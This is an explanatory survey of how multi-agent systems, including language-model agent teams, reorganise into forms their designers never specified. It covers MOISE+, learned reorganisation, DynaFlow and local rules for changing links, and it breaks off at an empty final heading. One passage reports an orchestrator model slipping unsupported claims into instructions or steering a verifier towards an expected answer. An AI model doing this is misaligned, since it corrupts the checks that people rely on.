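# How learning agents reorganise a multi-agent system into forms its designer never specified

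## What an agent organisation is and when its form counts as unspecified

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs that act in a shared environment and whose results depend on one another. Each program is an agent, meaning that it perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Examples include robots that share warehouse aisles and copies of a language model that write a report together. The agents usually have an organisation, which is a fairly stable pattern of roles, links and authority. A designer usually chooses this pattern beforehand. But learning agents change their behaviour with experience, and this can change the organisation too, sometimes into a form the designer never specified.

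The idea of an agent is older than language models. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, takes the classic definition from a 1995 paper by Wooldridge and Jennings, which describes an agent as a computing system in some environment that acts flexibly and on its own to meet its design objectives. A thermostat is about the simplest case. It reads the temperature, compares it with a set point and switches the heater. A learning agent also improves its performance through experience. The definition doesn't specify how an agent gets from perceiving to acting, so the agent can use a large language model, a planner or a list of rules. Botti concludes that "agentic AI" is largely a new label for an old subject, and that people who build such systems should use the existing theory.

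Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define the organisation of a multi-agent system as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern its behaviour. They hold that every such system has one, even if it is implicit and informal. In a hierarchy, information travels up a tree of agents and instructions travel down, which limits each agent's contacts but makes the agent at the top a single point of failure. Members of a team put a common goal above their individual gain. A coalition forms for one purpose and dissolves when that purpose no longer applies. In a market, agents bid for goods or tasks, and a seller or auctioneer picks the winner. No single form suits every situation, which is one reason to want a system that can change its own form. Horling and Lesser credit this idea, called organisational self-design, to work Corkill and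 Lesser published in 1983.

### What a designer writes down

To tell whether a team has departed from its organisation, we need a record of what the designer intended. The MOISE+ model gives designers a language for writing this record, which it calls the organisational specification. In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) divide the specification into these three parts and illustrate it with a football team.

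The structural part names the roles, such as goalkeeper, back and coach, and joins them by links. An acquaintance link lets the agent in one role know about the agent in another. A communication link lets it send messages as well, and an authority link lets it give orders. Each stronger link brings the weaker ones with it:

link(a, b, authority) ⇒ link(a, b, communication) ⇒ link(a, b, acquaintance)

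Roles belong to groups, and the designer limits how many agents may fill each one. For example, a defence has one goalkeeper and exactly three backs. An agent may hold two roles at once only if the designer has declared them compatible.

The functional part is a tree of goals, with "score a goal" at the root and the steps that the players take in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives below it. The designer groups these goals into missions, and an agent that commits to a mission takes on every goal in it. The deontic part links roles to missions through permissions and obligations. *S-Moise+* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2005) describes a version in which a back may take on the first mission of a side attack, while a midfielder must take on the second and an attacker the third. Since only the deontic part connects the team's structure to its plans, the team can change either without changing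 the other.

A specification needs agents to fill its roles. *Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) names twelve agents for a football team, including Marcos as goalkeeper, Scolari as coach, and Cafu as both leader and midfielder. If Cafu gives up the leadership, the team is no longer well formed, even though the specification has not changed.

In the 2002 model, agents decide for themselves whether to follow the rules. The 2005 software adds a manager program, to which an agent must apply for a role. The program rejects any request that would exceed the permitted numbers, combine incompatible roles or create a role or group outside the specification. It does not enforce authority links, so a coach has the right to give orders but other agents may not carry them out. Hübner and colleagues explain that enforcing these links would probably require changes to the agents' own reasoning.

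The 2002 paper explains the purpose of this machinery most clearly in set notation. Let E be all the behaviours possible in the environment, P those that achieve the system's purpose, and S those that the structure allows. A good structure brings the overlap of E and S close to P. But S may not cover all of P, in which case the structure excludes some useful behaviour, and agents that learn only from a reward for achieving the purpose may well find it.

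Researchers now write specifications of this sort for language-model agents too. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, used the MOISE+ vocabulary to describe two organisations with the same five roles: Researcher, Analyst, Writer, Critic and Manager. In the flat form, the Manager had permission to comment on a worker's output. In the hierarchical form, the Manager's directive obliged the worker to revise, at most twice per run. Authority was not quite the only difference, because the hierarchical Manager also read the team's whole shared record, while the flat one read only the latest output. Each team wrote one business report on each of 43 laptops, and the same five language models that had supplied the workers marked the results. The flat team scored slightly higher on usefulness (4.715 to 4.621 out of 5) and on clarity. Although the designer's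 specification had changed only slightly, the hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

Agachan and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about Botti's advice to reuse the old theory. Older results about hierarchy may not carry over to language-model teams, because in classical systems the code fixed how an agent responded to authority. In a language-model team, an instruction passes on a task and also changes the text the worker writes.

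*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a newer formal definition, in which an organisation consists of roles, a model assigned to each role, a coordination mechanism and a chart of responsibilities. The paper treats the agents' procedure for collaborating as a separate component, so a designer can replace it without changing the organisation. By contrast, most current agentic systems treat agents as self-contained and place them under no explicit norms or institutions, according to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025). The closest thing to a specification in those systems is what the designer put into the prompts, the code and the coordination protocol. The coordination protocol is the fixed procedure that determines which agent acts when and what each agent can see.

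### Plans from above and patterns from below

In *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2009), Picard, Hübner and colleagues distinguish the formal organisation from the one that an observer sees. In their example, a school has documents about how it is supposed to run, but a visitor may find that it runs differently. They sort multi-agent systems on a grid by where the organisation comes from and whether the agents have any representation of it.

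| | Agents unaware of the organisation | Agents aware of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the agents up | An ant colony, where individual behaviour in a shared environment produces the pattern | A coalition, where each agent keeps a local picture of the others it depends on |
| Built from the plan down | Software whose code a designer generates from an organisational model | A MOISE+ team, whose agents can read the specification and possibly change it |

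Both axes are continuous, so a real system may fall between two cells. For large and complex systems, Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015), in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, prefer a plan from above because patterns that grow from below can be harmful. However, a plan that is easier to check is also harder to adapt.

The two main terms for organisational change belong to different regions of this grid. Reorganisation, as Picard and colleagues define it, happens where the organisation is explicit and the agents know about it. The agents, or somebody outside the system, find that the organisation no longer fits and directly change its roles, specification or patterns of cooperation. Self-organisation happens in the top row. Agents that handle only local information, and do not see the whole organisation, respond to pressure from their environment by changing their neighbours, specialisms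 or surroundings. These changes indirectly alter the organisation. Coalitions fall somewhere between the two.

*Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) defines self-organisation more broadly, as any change of organisation at run time that needs no explicit command from outside. A system with a central controller inside it can therefore self-organise, though only in a weak sense. The paper's example is a termite colony that builds its arches at a distance set by the queen's pheromone. If one agent rewrote the plan for its whole group, the change would count as self-organisation under this definition, but as reorganisation under that of Picard and colleagues. Their narrower usage is more informative because it separates changes that leave the designer an edited plan to read from changes that may leave no plan at all.

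Organisational change also varies in how much the designer settles in advance. In what Picard and colleagues call a predefined change, the designer fixes both the moment and the outcome, as when a football team agrees before kick-off to change its formation in the thirtieth minute. In a controlled change, the designer fixes only the procedure. Somebody monitors the system, and when performance drops, the agents or an outside controller draw up alternatives, select one and install it. Diagnosis is difficult because poor results can come from a bad specification, the wrong agent in a role, or a goal that no organisation could reach. In an emergent change, the designer has no strategy for the whole system. The agents have only the means to notice, each from its own position, that something fits badly, and to act on it. Surveillance drones, for instance, may drop a leader whose communications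 have become too weak.

*Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) distinguishes two terms that many authors use as synonyms. A system shows emergence when interactions among its parts produce a coherent pattern at the level of the whole that is new with respect to the individual parts. It shows self-organisation when it acquires and maintains structure without outside control. Either can occur without the other. Agents that elect a new controller when the old one becomes less suitable are organising themselves, but nothing emerges, since the controller holds an explicit plan of the whole. The volume of a gas emerges from the attraction and repulsion of its particles, but the gas is not self-organising because its amount of order stays the same.

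An organisation can be new with respect to its parts without surprising the designer. An engineer who programs robots to behave like ants may know that trails will form, although no robot contains a description of a trail. Here, an organisation counts as unspecified if no specification describes it, even if someone predicted it. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues hold that a phenomenon counts as emergent only if an observer can perceive it and characterise it as such. Two observers who describe a team differently could therefore disagree about whether it has formed a new organisation.

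### Four degrees of departure

Consider an invented delivery team of five agents, A to E. The designer writes the following specification and makes A the first dispatcher.

| Role | Number of agents | Links | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 1 | Authority over every courier | Must assign each parcel to a courier |
| Courier | 4 | Communication with the dispatcher | Must deliver the parcels it receives; may return a parcel to the depot |

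One more rule forbids couriers to exchange parcels. The team can depart from this plan to four different degrees:

1. The same roles pass to other agents. A loses its radio connection, so B becomes the dispatcher and A delivers parcels. The specification stands as the designer wrote it.
2. The system picks another organisation from the designer's list. Suppose that the designer has also stored a market, in which couriers bid for each parcel and the one with the shortest detour wins. When orders pile up, the team adopts it.
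3. The system builds a new organisation from the designer's vocabulary. The team draws up a chain of command in which A directs B and C, B directs D, and C directs E. The designer never listed this form, but did define the dispatcher, the courier and the authority link that make it up.
4. A pattern forms that the specification has no terms for, or that it forbids. D and E fall into the habit of following whatever route C takes, and so C leads them without any role or link to that effect. Or B and D start to swap parcels at the same bridge every morning, against the rule.

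Picard and colleagues supply most of the distinctions behind this scale, although they do not rank them. They distinguish a new allocation of roles from a new specification, and they distinguish searching a library of ready-made organisations from creating one on demand. Creating one on demand means searching a huge space, but the organisational model still bounds that space, which separates the chain of command from the habit of following C. They also contrast regimented constraints, which agents cannot violate, with enforced constraints, which agents may violate while they explore new arrangements. B and D can make a practice of swapping parcels only if the ban is enforced rather than regimented.

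Some cases don't belong on the scale. If the designer had ordered the team to switch to the market at five o'clock, the switch would be part of the plan. A single swapped parcel breaks the rules, but swapping changes the organisation only once it becomes a stable pattern.

The scale measures how far an organisation is from a particular specification, not whether it is better or new to the world, so the degree depends on how much the designer wrote. If the vocabulary had included a scout and a link for couriers who follow a scout, the arrangement between C, D and E would have reached the third degree at most. If a designer only tells the agents to work together, the specification has almost no terms, and nearly any pattern they form will reach the fourth degree. A report that agents went beyond their design therefore means little unless the reader knows how detailed the design was.

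The degree also doesn't settle how the change came about. D and E might follow C because a programmer gave every courier a fixed rule to take the freshest track, because they picked up the habit by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), or, if they are language-model agents, because they discussed it and agreed. Each case therefore raises three questions: which degree the system reached, by what means, and whether learning was the cause.

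Testing the last part requires a comparison. One could rerun the delivery team on the same streets with every agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, frozen as it was on the first day. If D and E still fall in behind C, the street layout or the agents' original rules are enough to explain the pattern. One could also let the agents learn but change the coordination protocol, in case C leads only because the protocol always lets it move first. Agachan and colleagues narrowed down a cause in a similar way. Their hierarchical team's first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat team's reports, which suggests that the later gap came from the forced revisions rather than the mere presence of a Manager with authority.

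For language-model agents, it also matters when the learning took place. A model may have acquired a tendency to defer to managers during training, before it joined a team, and may learn nothing more while the team is at work. Freezing its policy for the run would then leave the pattern of deference intact, even though learning had produced it.

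## Systems that rewrite an explicit plan of their organisation

A team whose organisation is written down as a specification can reorganise by editing it. So and Durfee (1993), in *An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change*, divided this work into four tasks: monitoring how well the present structure works, designing alternatives, selecting the best one, and implementing it without losing the work in progress. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2004), in *Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation*, turned these tasks into a procedure that a team specified in MOISE+ could carry out on itself. Learning can be used in any of the four tasks. Which task uses it largely determines how far a team can move from its designer's intentions, because agents that learn to pick a plan from a list have much less freedom than agents that learn to write plans.

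### The cycle and the agents that run it

Hübner and colleagues gave the procedure to a special group within the team. They also specified this group in MOISE+, so any agent that could read the team's plan could also read the rules for changing it.

| Phase | Who carries it out | What passes to the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A monitor | A description of the fault |
| Design | Designers whom the organisation manager invites | One plan of changes from each designer |
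| Selection | A selector | The chosen plan |
| Implementation | The organisation manager | The edited specification, under which the team carries on |

The organisation manager has authority over every other agent and makes the edits. A historian records each new role, commitment and edit, and the monitor and designers use this record. Some designers are experts who study the whole organisation from outside and must make a proposal once they accept the job. Ordinary team members may also act as designers. They see only their own part of the organisation, but they know from practice how it works.

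A plan of changes is an ordered list of edits, such as adding a role or removing an obligation. It can cover the whole specification or one part of it, so a designer can change a football team's tactics without changing its positions.

### Where each phase can fail

A monitor may blame the organisation for a fault that lies elsewhere. Hübner and colleagues express this risk with the sets E (possible behaviours), S (those the structure allows) and P (those that achieve the purpose), and add F, the behaviours that the team's shared plans promote. In a well-organised team, at least one behaviour lies in all four sets:

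E ∩ S ∩ F ∩ P ≠ ∅

In the delivery team example, if a flood has closed every road, E and P have nothing in common and no new structure will get the parcels delivered. If a road is open but the rules forbid couriers to use it, the fault is in S and an edit can help. An edit can also help if the rules permit the road but none of the team's plans uses it. A monitor that records only late parcels cannot distinguish these cases.

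Systems can reorganise for reasons other than poor results. Hexmoor's *Oversight of Reorganization in Massive Multiagent Systems* reviews systems that reorganise on a timetable, when a role falls vacant, or to exploit a recent event, and adds a human operator who can guide the change.

Designers have too many possible organisations to consider them all. So and Durfee judged that there were exponentially many combinations of task and organisation, and began with a few types of each. Mahani (2012), in *Strategic Structural Reorganization in Multi-agent Systems Inspired by Social Organization Theory*, counts only the ways to assign n agents within one candidate structure. There are n! ways if each agent takes a single role (about 3.6 million for ten agents) and nⁿ if agents may hold several (10 billion).

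The selector needs a way to compare plans that the team has never tried. For a simple enough task, it can calculate the answer. So and Durfee considered agents that add N numbers, where an agent spends time τ on each number and a message takes time δ. One agent working alone needs Nτ. The alternative is a binary tree, in which each agent splits its numbers in half, passes the halves down and adds the two results that come back. If messages are faster than additions (δ < τ), the tree needs

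T(N) = 2δ(log₂N − 1) + 2τ log₂N

For four numbers, the tree takes 4τ + 2δ, so it is slower than one agent. For 64 numbers, with δ equal to half of τ, the tree takes 17τ and the single agent 64τ. But if a message takes 5τ, the tree takes 82τ by So and Durfee's formula for slow messages, and the single agent is faster again. Few real tasks allow such a formula, and without one the selector has to learn by trial.

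Implementing a new plan can interrupt agents partway through a job. Suppose the delivery team's new plan has no couriers, and B is holding a parcel when the edit takes effect. Hübner and colleagues ask what an agent should do with the commitments it made under a role that no longer exists. Their plan of changes requires the designer to decide the order of the edits, for example whether to add the new role before removing the old one. They present this as a solution to the implementation problem, but ordering the edits doesn't determine what B should do with the parcel.

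### A soccer team that learned which proposal to accept

Hübner and colleagues tested the cycle in 2004 on simulated robot soccer. Their team had five positions, each with its own area of the field, and always played the same opponent, the best team supplied with the simulator. A match lasted 120,000 steps. The monitor triggered a reorganisation every 24,000 steps, without checking whether the team needed one. The researchers accepted this because the learning algorithm had to explore.

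Each of the nine designer agents made the same proposal every time. One proposed larger areas for the players, another a formation with one back, one midfielder and three attackers, and another a change in the players' goals. The selector could accept one of the nine proposals or leave the organisation unchanged. It chose among these ten options five times per match, so there were 100,000 possible sequences of decisions.

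The selector learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of how well things go after action a in situation s. Here, s combined the score with the number of the reorganisation, from first to fifth. The reward r was the number of goals scored minus the number conceded after the change. At the next reorganisation, in situation s′, the selector updated its estimate:

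Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate α, which began at 0.2, determines how much of this difference the selector adds to the old estimate. The factor γ, set at 0.9, gives later goals slightly less weight than immediate ones. To keep exploring, the selector chose at random with a probability that started at 0.5 and fell by 0.0001 per match.

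Hübner and colleagues report that the selector took about 480 matches to learn a good sequence of reorganisations, and they show the scores over 2,000 matches. They show no scores for a team that kept its first formation or for a selector that chose entirely at random, so it is hard to tell how much the learning improved the scores. With their settings, the selector was still choosing at random about 45% of the time at match 480.

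The experiment shows that a team can learn when to change its own specification. But a programmer had written all nine proposals, which restricted the changes the team could make. Mahani also complains that hard-coded designers limited the space of organisations. The team might have arrived at a combination nobody had listed, such as enlarged areas within the attacking formation, but it could not have invented a new position.

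### Agents that split, merge and diagnose themselves

In older work, the individual agents did the redesigning. Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser (1990), in *An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems*, studied agents built as production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules. An overloaded agent split so that its parts could work in parallel. When the load lightened, agents merged and freed the hardware. Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo (1992), in *Organization self-design of distributed production systems*, treat splitting and merging as the two basic operations of reorganisation. These operations change the number of agents and how knowledge is distributed among them. To split and merge, the agents need an explicit record of which of them may or must interact.

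As Mahani describes it, each agent had information about its own load and the organisation's response time, but not about the load on any other agent. If the response time exceeded the deadline and an agent was completely busy, that agent split. Idle agents merged. This could produce a number of agents and a division of rules among them that nobody had planned, but the agents followed thresholds set by a programmer and did not improve with practice.

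In *Organizational self-design in semi-dynamic environments*, Kamboj and Decker (2007) extended the approach to resources other than processor time and made it more robust. They compared it with the contract net, a procedure in which agents bid for each task as it arises and form no lasting structure. The self-designing agents performed better and adapted more flexibly. They argue that this is because most environments change only in part, so a structure fixed at design time goes out of date, while a procedure that starts afresh with every task makes no use of what has stayed the same.

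*Using Self-Diagnosis to Adapt Organizational Structures* (Horling, Benyo and Lesser, 1999; also a 2001 conference paper) addressed the monitor's problem of finding the real fault. Each agent held two models of its work. One described everything the agent could do and every other agent it could deal with. The other was a copy limited to the options the organisation currently assigned to it. The agent planned from this copy and reorganised by editing it.

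A diagnostic system inside each agent decided on the edits in three stages. It noted symptoms, such as a missed deadline, and traced them through a network of possible causes to a diagnosis, such as an overloaded transporter or too many conflicts over a route. Each diagnosis then led to a reaction, so a factory might remove a busy transporter from its list. The system could revise its confidence in a diagnosis as more evidence came in, but it had hardly any selection phase, because it carried out every reaction that came up.

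Horling and colleagues tested the system with four factories and four transporters. The transporters had to pass through narrow doorways one at a time. The system ran once with a fixed, arbitrary organisation, once with diagnosis of how factories chose transporters, and once with diagnosis of routes as well. They measured average production delays for five products, the last of which combined four other resources.

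| Organisation | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 | Product 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 261.9 | 94.5 | 253.6 | 252.0 | 422.0 |
| Diagnosis of transporter choice | 97.8 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 118.9 |
| Diagnosis of routes as well | 93.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 96.5 | 99.6 |

Most of the gain came from the choice of transporter. Adding routes helped mainly with the complicated fifth product and slightly lengthened the delays for two others. Horling and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the improvement depends on the poor organisation they started from. The transporters learned in a modest way, by trying different probabilities for each route until they met few conflicts. Still, the designer had to foresee every type of fault and provide a reaction to it.

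### Changing the type of structure

Most early systems resized or rewired one kind of structure, for instance by making a hierarchy deeper. Mahani wanted agents to move from one kind to another. In her main example, predators hunted prey on a 20-by-20 grid. In a coalition, all members were equals and shared what they saw. In a team, only the leader shared information, and the others acted on it instead of their own observations. The "dynamic" organisation used a coalition to find prey and switched to a team to catch it, on the theory that searching benefits from many observers and chasing from a single leader.

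Mahani scored each hunt by the share of prey caught and the speed of the catch, and ran 75 simulations in each condition. With four predators, the coalition scored 0.170 and the dynamic organisation 0.117. With twelve, the dynamic organisation led with 0.365, compared with 0.328 for the team and 0.322 for the coalition. The table of total costs repeats the figures for messages alone for two of the three organisations, so the effect on cost is unclear.

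A second test used a cow-herding contest with ten agents on each side. The dynamic organisation won 50 of the 58 matches against the coalition that had a winner, but only 30 of 57 against the team. Mahani concludes that reorganisation becomes more useful as tasks become more complex. The hunting results support this if a larger group of predators counts as a more complex task, but the herding results support it only weakly. The dynamic organisation beat the coalition by 17 matches to 3 in the simplest of the three herding worlds and by 14 to 4 in the most complex, so its lead did not grow. Against the team, it went only from one win behind in the simplest world to two ahead in the most complex. In both tests, Mahani had written the two structures beforehand and decided which to use for each task, so the agents reached the second degree of departure without learning anything.

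### Language models take over the design phase

Programmers always had to draft new organisations themselves, but a language model can now do it in seconds. The specification in these systems is usually a graph or a program. In a graph, each node is a call to a language model with its own instructions, and each edge sends one agent's output to another.

Two projects from 2024 established the approach. GPTSwarm, by Zhuge and colleagues, treated a team of agents as a graph, and an optimiser adjusted the connections between agents according to their accuracy on the task (*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune had a language model write new agent systems as code, test them, and store them in an archive it could use to develop further designs. They argued that a general programming language can express any computation, so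 a search through code could in principle find any agent system.

*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) argues that no single multi-agent design suits every query. Its system, MaAS, learns a probability distribution over many designs and draws one for each query. Each design has several layers, built from a list of components such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between agents. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes that MaAS gives easy queries a small team and hard ones a larger team.

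*MAS-ZERO* (2025) describes a system that designs a team of agents while working on a question. A language model called the meta-agent splits the question into subtasks and proposes a team made from given building blocks. It then reviews the team's intermediate outputs to check whether each subtask was solvable, and revises the design accordingly. The meta-agent starts with no information about its component agents' strengths. It infers them from a library of earlier attempts, without being given the correct answers.

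*MAS-Loop* (2026) points out that a system like MAS-ZERO must repeat its search for every task and carries no experience from one task to another. A trained orchestrator, a model that has learned to assemble teams, avoids this. But most trained orchestrators choose a team in one attempt and learn nothing from the intermediate steps of the team's work. MAS-Loop uses these steps in training and also trains a judge to rank candidate teams, which amounts to a learned selection phase.

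According to *EvoSteer* (2026), a badly configured team is hard to detect because its output still looks plausible, and most systems revise the team only after a batch of runs has ended. EvoSteer's orchestrator instead repairs the team during a run, using a learned estimate of how well the run is going. It outperformed earlier search-based and trained systems on every benchmark in the paper.

The system in *MANTA* (2026) follows the 2004 cycle most closely. A planner designs the team, and after each turn an auditor looks for unresolved issues, low confidence and evidence that has not reached the agents that need it. A repair may add an agent, change an edge or alter what an agent can see. The planner and the auditor are language models, but ordinary code applies the repair to a copy of the structure and checks that all roles and references are valid. This code does much the same job as the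 organisation manager in the soccer team.

Some recent systems reorganise themselves without training a model. *WorkflowOps* (2026) describes one that keeps statistics on which agents have followed one another in past work, uses them to build each new graph, and creates an agent when the existing pool lacks a suitable one. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) reports on another, SEW, which mutates whole workflow descriptions, including ones written in Python. These mutations change the sequence of calls and the feedback paths but not the agents' parameters.

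### An organisation written in JavaScript

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynaFlow*, trained a language model to write organisations as free-form programs. The main agent is a version of Qwen3.5-27B, and its sub-agents are untrained copies of the same model. For each question, the system works as follows:

1. The main agent answers directly, uses a tool such as web search, or writes a JavaScript program that sets up a team.
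2. The program gives each sub-agent its instructions, determines which sub-agents work in parallel, and passes outputs from earlier stages to later ones.
3. The system runs the program within a resource budget and returns the result, along with a record of what each sub-agent produced.
4. The main agent reads this record and either answers or writes another program to check, correct or extend the work.

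One such program had to find the nickname of the city where a venue stood. It had one sub-agent identify the city, then had another look up the nickname, and then checked that both steps concerned the same place.

The main agent learned by imitation. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Max, wrote demonstrations, and Li and colleagues kept 2,257 that led to correct answers and left the actual problem solving to the sub-agents. A correct answer can still come from a badly run team, so they had a language model inspect the programs for three defects. The main agent might have slipped its own unsupported claims into the instructions, pushed a verifier towards an expected answer, or failed to pass on information. The 712 demonstrations that survived formed a second round of training. In both rounds, the training minimised

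−Σ log π(r, a₁ | I, q)

where I stands for the task instructions, q for the question, r for the demonstrator's reasoning and a₁ for the first program it wrote. The formula rewards the main agent's policy, π, for giving a high probability to what the demonstrator did. It covers only the first program for each question. The main agent can redesign its team after seeing the results, but this training never taught it how.

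The test had 688 questions, covering competition mathematics, multilingual mathematics, graduate-level science, and general-knowledge questions that require several searches. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Main agent | Works alone | Chooses whether to use a team | Must use a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.51 | 65.12 | 75.87 |
| After the first round | 76.74 | 84.45 | 85.47 |
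| After the second round | 77.18 | 87.94 | 88.08 |

The sub-agents did not change, so the rise from 75.87% to 88.08% came from the main agent, which designed the teams and put together their final answers. Before training, requiring the model to use a team gave worse results than the model alone on every set of questions except the one that needed web search. After training, the main agent was also fairly good at selecting questions that didn't need a team, and it answered 47.1% of the questions directly with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit of filtering the demonstrations is less certain, because the second round also added more training. Li and colleagues note that separating the two effects requires a comparison with a random subset of the same size.

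DynaFlow's main result is a lead of 10.90 percentage points over the best rival method, in which a single model criticises and revises its own answer. Nearly all of this lead comes from the 200 search questions, for which the rival had no web access. On the other 488 questions, the paper's scores imply 439 correct answers for DynaFlow and 435 for the rival. A fairer comparison for the search questions is the untrained model with web search, which got 77.5% right, against 83.5% for DynaFlow's compulsory teams. The training clearly taught the main agent to organise a team, but outside the search questions the team did little better than a single model revising its own answer.

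### Who does the redesigning

In the early systems, the agents that did the work could also help change the organisation. Ishida and colleagues' agents split themselves, and Horling and colleagues' factories edited their own lists of transporters. Hübner and colleagues let any member of the team propose a plan, although in the soccer test only the nine specialists did so.

Most language-model systems now leave the redesign to a single component. In GPTSwarm and MaAS, an optimiser outside the team alters the graph, and the agents need no information about it. DynaFlow is an intermediate case, because its main agent belongs to the team and redesigns it during the work. The sub-agents have no part in the redesign, however, and the main agent learned how to do it beforehand from demonstrations that another model wrote and the researchers filtered. Puppeteer, a 2025 system covered in *Self-Improvement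 of Large Language Models*, gives a similar role to an orchestrator that learned through reinforcement which agent to activate next.

In these teams, therefore, one learner reorganises agents that do not learn, so it would be misleading to describe them as agents that learned to reorganise themselves. The same survey describes a more radical design, the hyperagent, which merges the agent that performs the task and the agent that improves it into one program that can rewrite both parts, including its own method of improvement. Control over the organisation is then no longer fixed outside the system. The distinction between using an agent and designing one also starts to disappear, as *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* observes of systems that rewire themselves.

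### Whether program code removes the limit

A system that edits a specification can only produce organisations that its design language can express, so the language the designer supplies limits how far the system can depart from the original plan.

| System | What the designer supplied | Furthest degree of departure |
|---|---|---|
| Mahani's predators | Two complete structures | Second |
| Hübner and colleagues' soccer team | Nine fixed proposals | Second, or third if edits combine into an unlisted formation |
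| Horling and colleagues' factories | The options open to each agent | Third |
| MaAS | A list of components | Third |
| DynaFlow | JavaScript and instructions in ordinary language | Third or fourth, depending on what counts as the designer's vocabulary |

Hu, Lu and Clune's argument for code is right about what a program can express. JavaScript has no list of permitted teams, and the main agent in DynaFlow can give a sub-agent any role it can describe. But the untrained model had the same language, and it usually gave the whole job to one sub-agent or made several unconnected calls. With training, the share of its programs that combined parallel and sequential stages rose from 3.4% to 85.6%, and the share that passed on earlier outputs with an instruction to use them rose from 12.6% to 97.7%. Since the language stayed the same, the untrained model must have been limited in practice by what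 it knew how to write.

The trained model's teams were also fairly conventional. Solvers and verifiers made up over 90% of the sub-agents on the mathematics questions. On the search questions, 59.6% were researchers, and most of the rest were verifiers. One would expect this from a model that learned by imitating demonstrations that another model had screened for good practice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Li and colleagues report the roles under a few broad headings, which could hide unusual ones. A system that learned from reward alone might stray further from convention.

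The system that runs the program in DynaFlow also limits how sub-agents can interact, because each one receives only the instructions and inputs that the program gives it. A sub-agent can't start a conversation with another or develop a habit of following it, as couriers D and E followed C, unless the main agent has written that link into the program.

Whether DynaFlow can reach the fourth degree depends partly on how the designer's vocabulary is defined. If it includes everything that JavaScript and English can express, then nothing the main agent writes can lie outside it, and the third degree is the maximum. If it includes only the handful of functions for calling sub-agents and running them in parallel, then almost any invented role lies outside it. On either reading, a more general language allows a wider range of plans, but the team can still adopt only an organisation that the main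 agent has written down first. A person can therefore read the program to find out who will do what, which nobody could have done with the couriers' habit.

Such an organisation could still form while the team carries out the plan. Li and colleagues examined DynaFlow's failures on science questions and found that a sub-agent's wrong intermediate conclusion could mislead the verifier meant to check it. If verifiers regularly deferred to the agents they check, the team would have a line of authority that appears nowhere in the program, but a few failures don't establish a stable pattern.

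## Agents that change their links by fixed local rules

A team can also self-organise, with each agent adjusting only its own links by a rule the designer wrote. The resulting network depends on what work arrives and which agents do it. These teams are the natural comparison for learning agents because they show how far an organisation can change when the rule for changing it stays fixed.

### How two agents value their relation

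Kota, Gibbins and Jennings (2012), in *Decentralized Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organizations*, wanted a method that needed no central manager and no list of faults foreseen by the designer. Their example is a university network in which a computer in a graphics lab gets its maps of Seoul from a machine in a geography lab. When the owner of that machine switches it off, the graphics computer asks a neighbour for the maps instead, and the neighbour has to forward every request to another machine. The graphics computer should notice this and link directly to the machine receiving the forwarded requests.

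In the simulation, a task is a tree of jobs, each of which needs a particular service and a set amount of computation. For example, one task begins with a geographical analysis that takes 20 units of computation. After that, agents can draw the city (12 units) and fetch the census data (3 units) in either order. The agent that finishes a job must find agents for the jobs directly below it in the tree. Each agent offers certain services and has a fixed capacity per time step.

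Two agents can stand in one of four relations:

- Strangers do not know about each other.
- Acquaintances know about each other but do not interact.
- Peers know which services the other provides and interact occasionally.
- A superior and a subordinate interact often, and the superior knows every service it can get through the subordinate, including those of the subordinate's own subordinates.

An agent does a job itself if it can and has spare capacity. Otherwise it looks for a suitable subordinate. If there is none but the agent can provide the service, it puts the job in its own queue. If it lacks the service, it tries its peers and finally hands the job back to a superior. An agent with many links therefore spends more computation searching through them.

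From time to time, a pair of agents works out whether another relation would suit the organisation better. The value of a change is the sum of five estimates:

V = Δload(x) + Δload(y) + Δload(others) + Δcost(messages) + Δcost(change)

Each term is positive if the change saves something and negative if it adds a burden. Suppose that agent x considers taking y as a subordinate. The first term is

Δload(x) = −M × A × (f / t)

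where M is the computation needed to consider one link, A is the number of jobs x has allocated so far, and f / t is the share of its time that x has spent with a full load and more work waiting. An agent that is never overloaded loses nothing by having another subordinate. The third term covers the agents in between. If many jobs that started at x reached y through a chain of other agents, a direct link would have spared those agents the work.

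As an example with invented figures, let M be 0.5, and suppose x has allocated 200 jobs and been overloaded for a quarter of its time. The first term is then −25. If the new relation adds 5 units to y's load, saves the agents in between 40, saves messages worth 8 and takes 1 to set up, V is 17. Making no change always scores 0, so the two agents make the change. They never disagree, because both count the benefit to the whole organisation rather than to themselves.

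These calculations also take up capacity, R units for each partner that an agent reviews. The agent reviews k randomly chosen partners, where k is the largest of three numbers: one, its free capacity divided by R, and a figure that rises if many of its recent reviews led to a change. An idle agent therefore uses its spare capacity to review its links, while a busy one reviews more of them only if its recent reviews have often led to changes.

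### How well the rule worked

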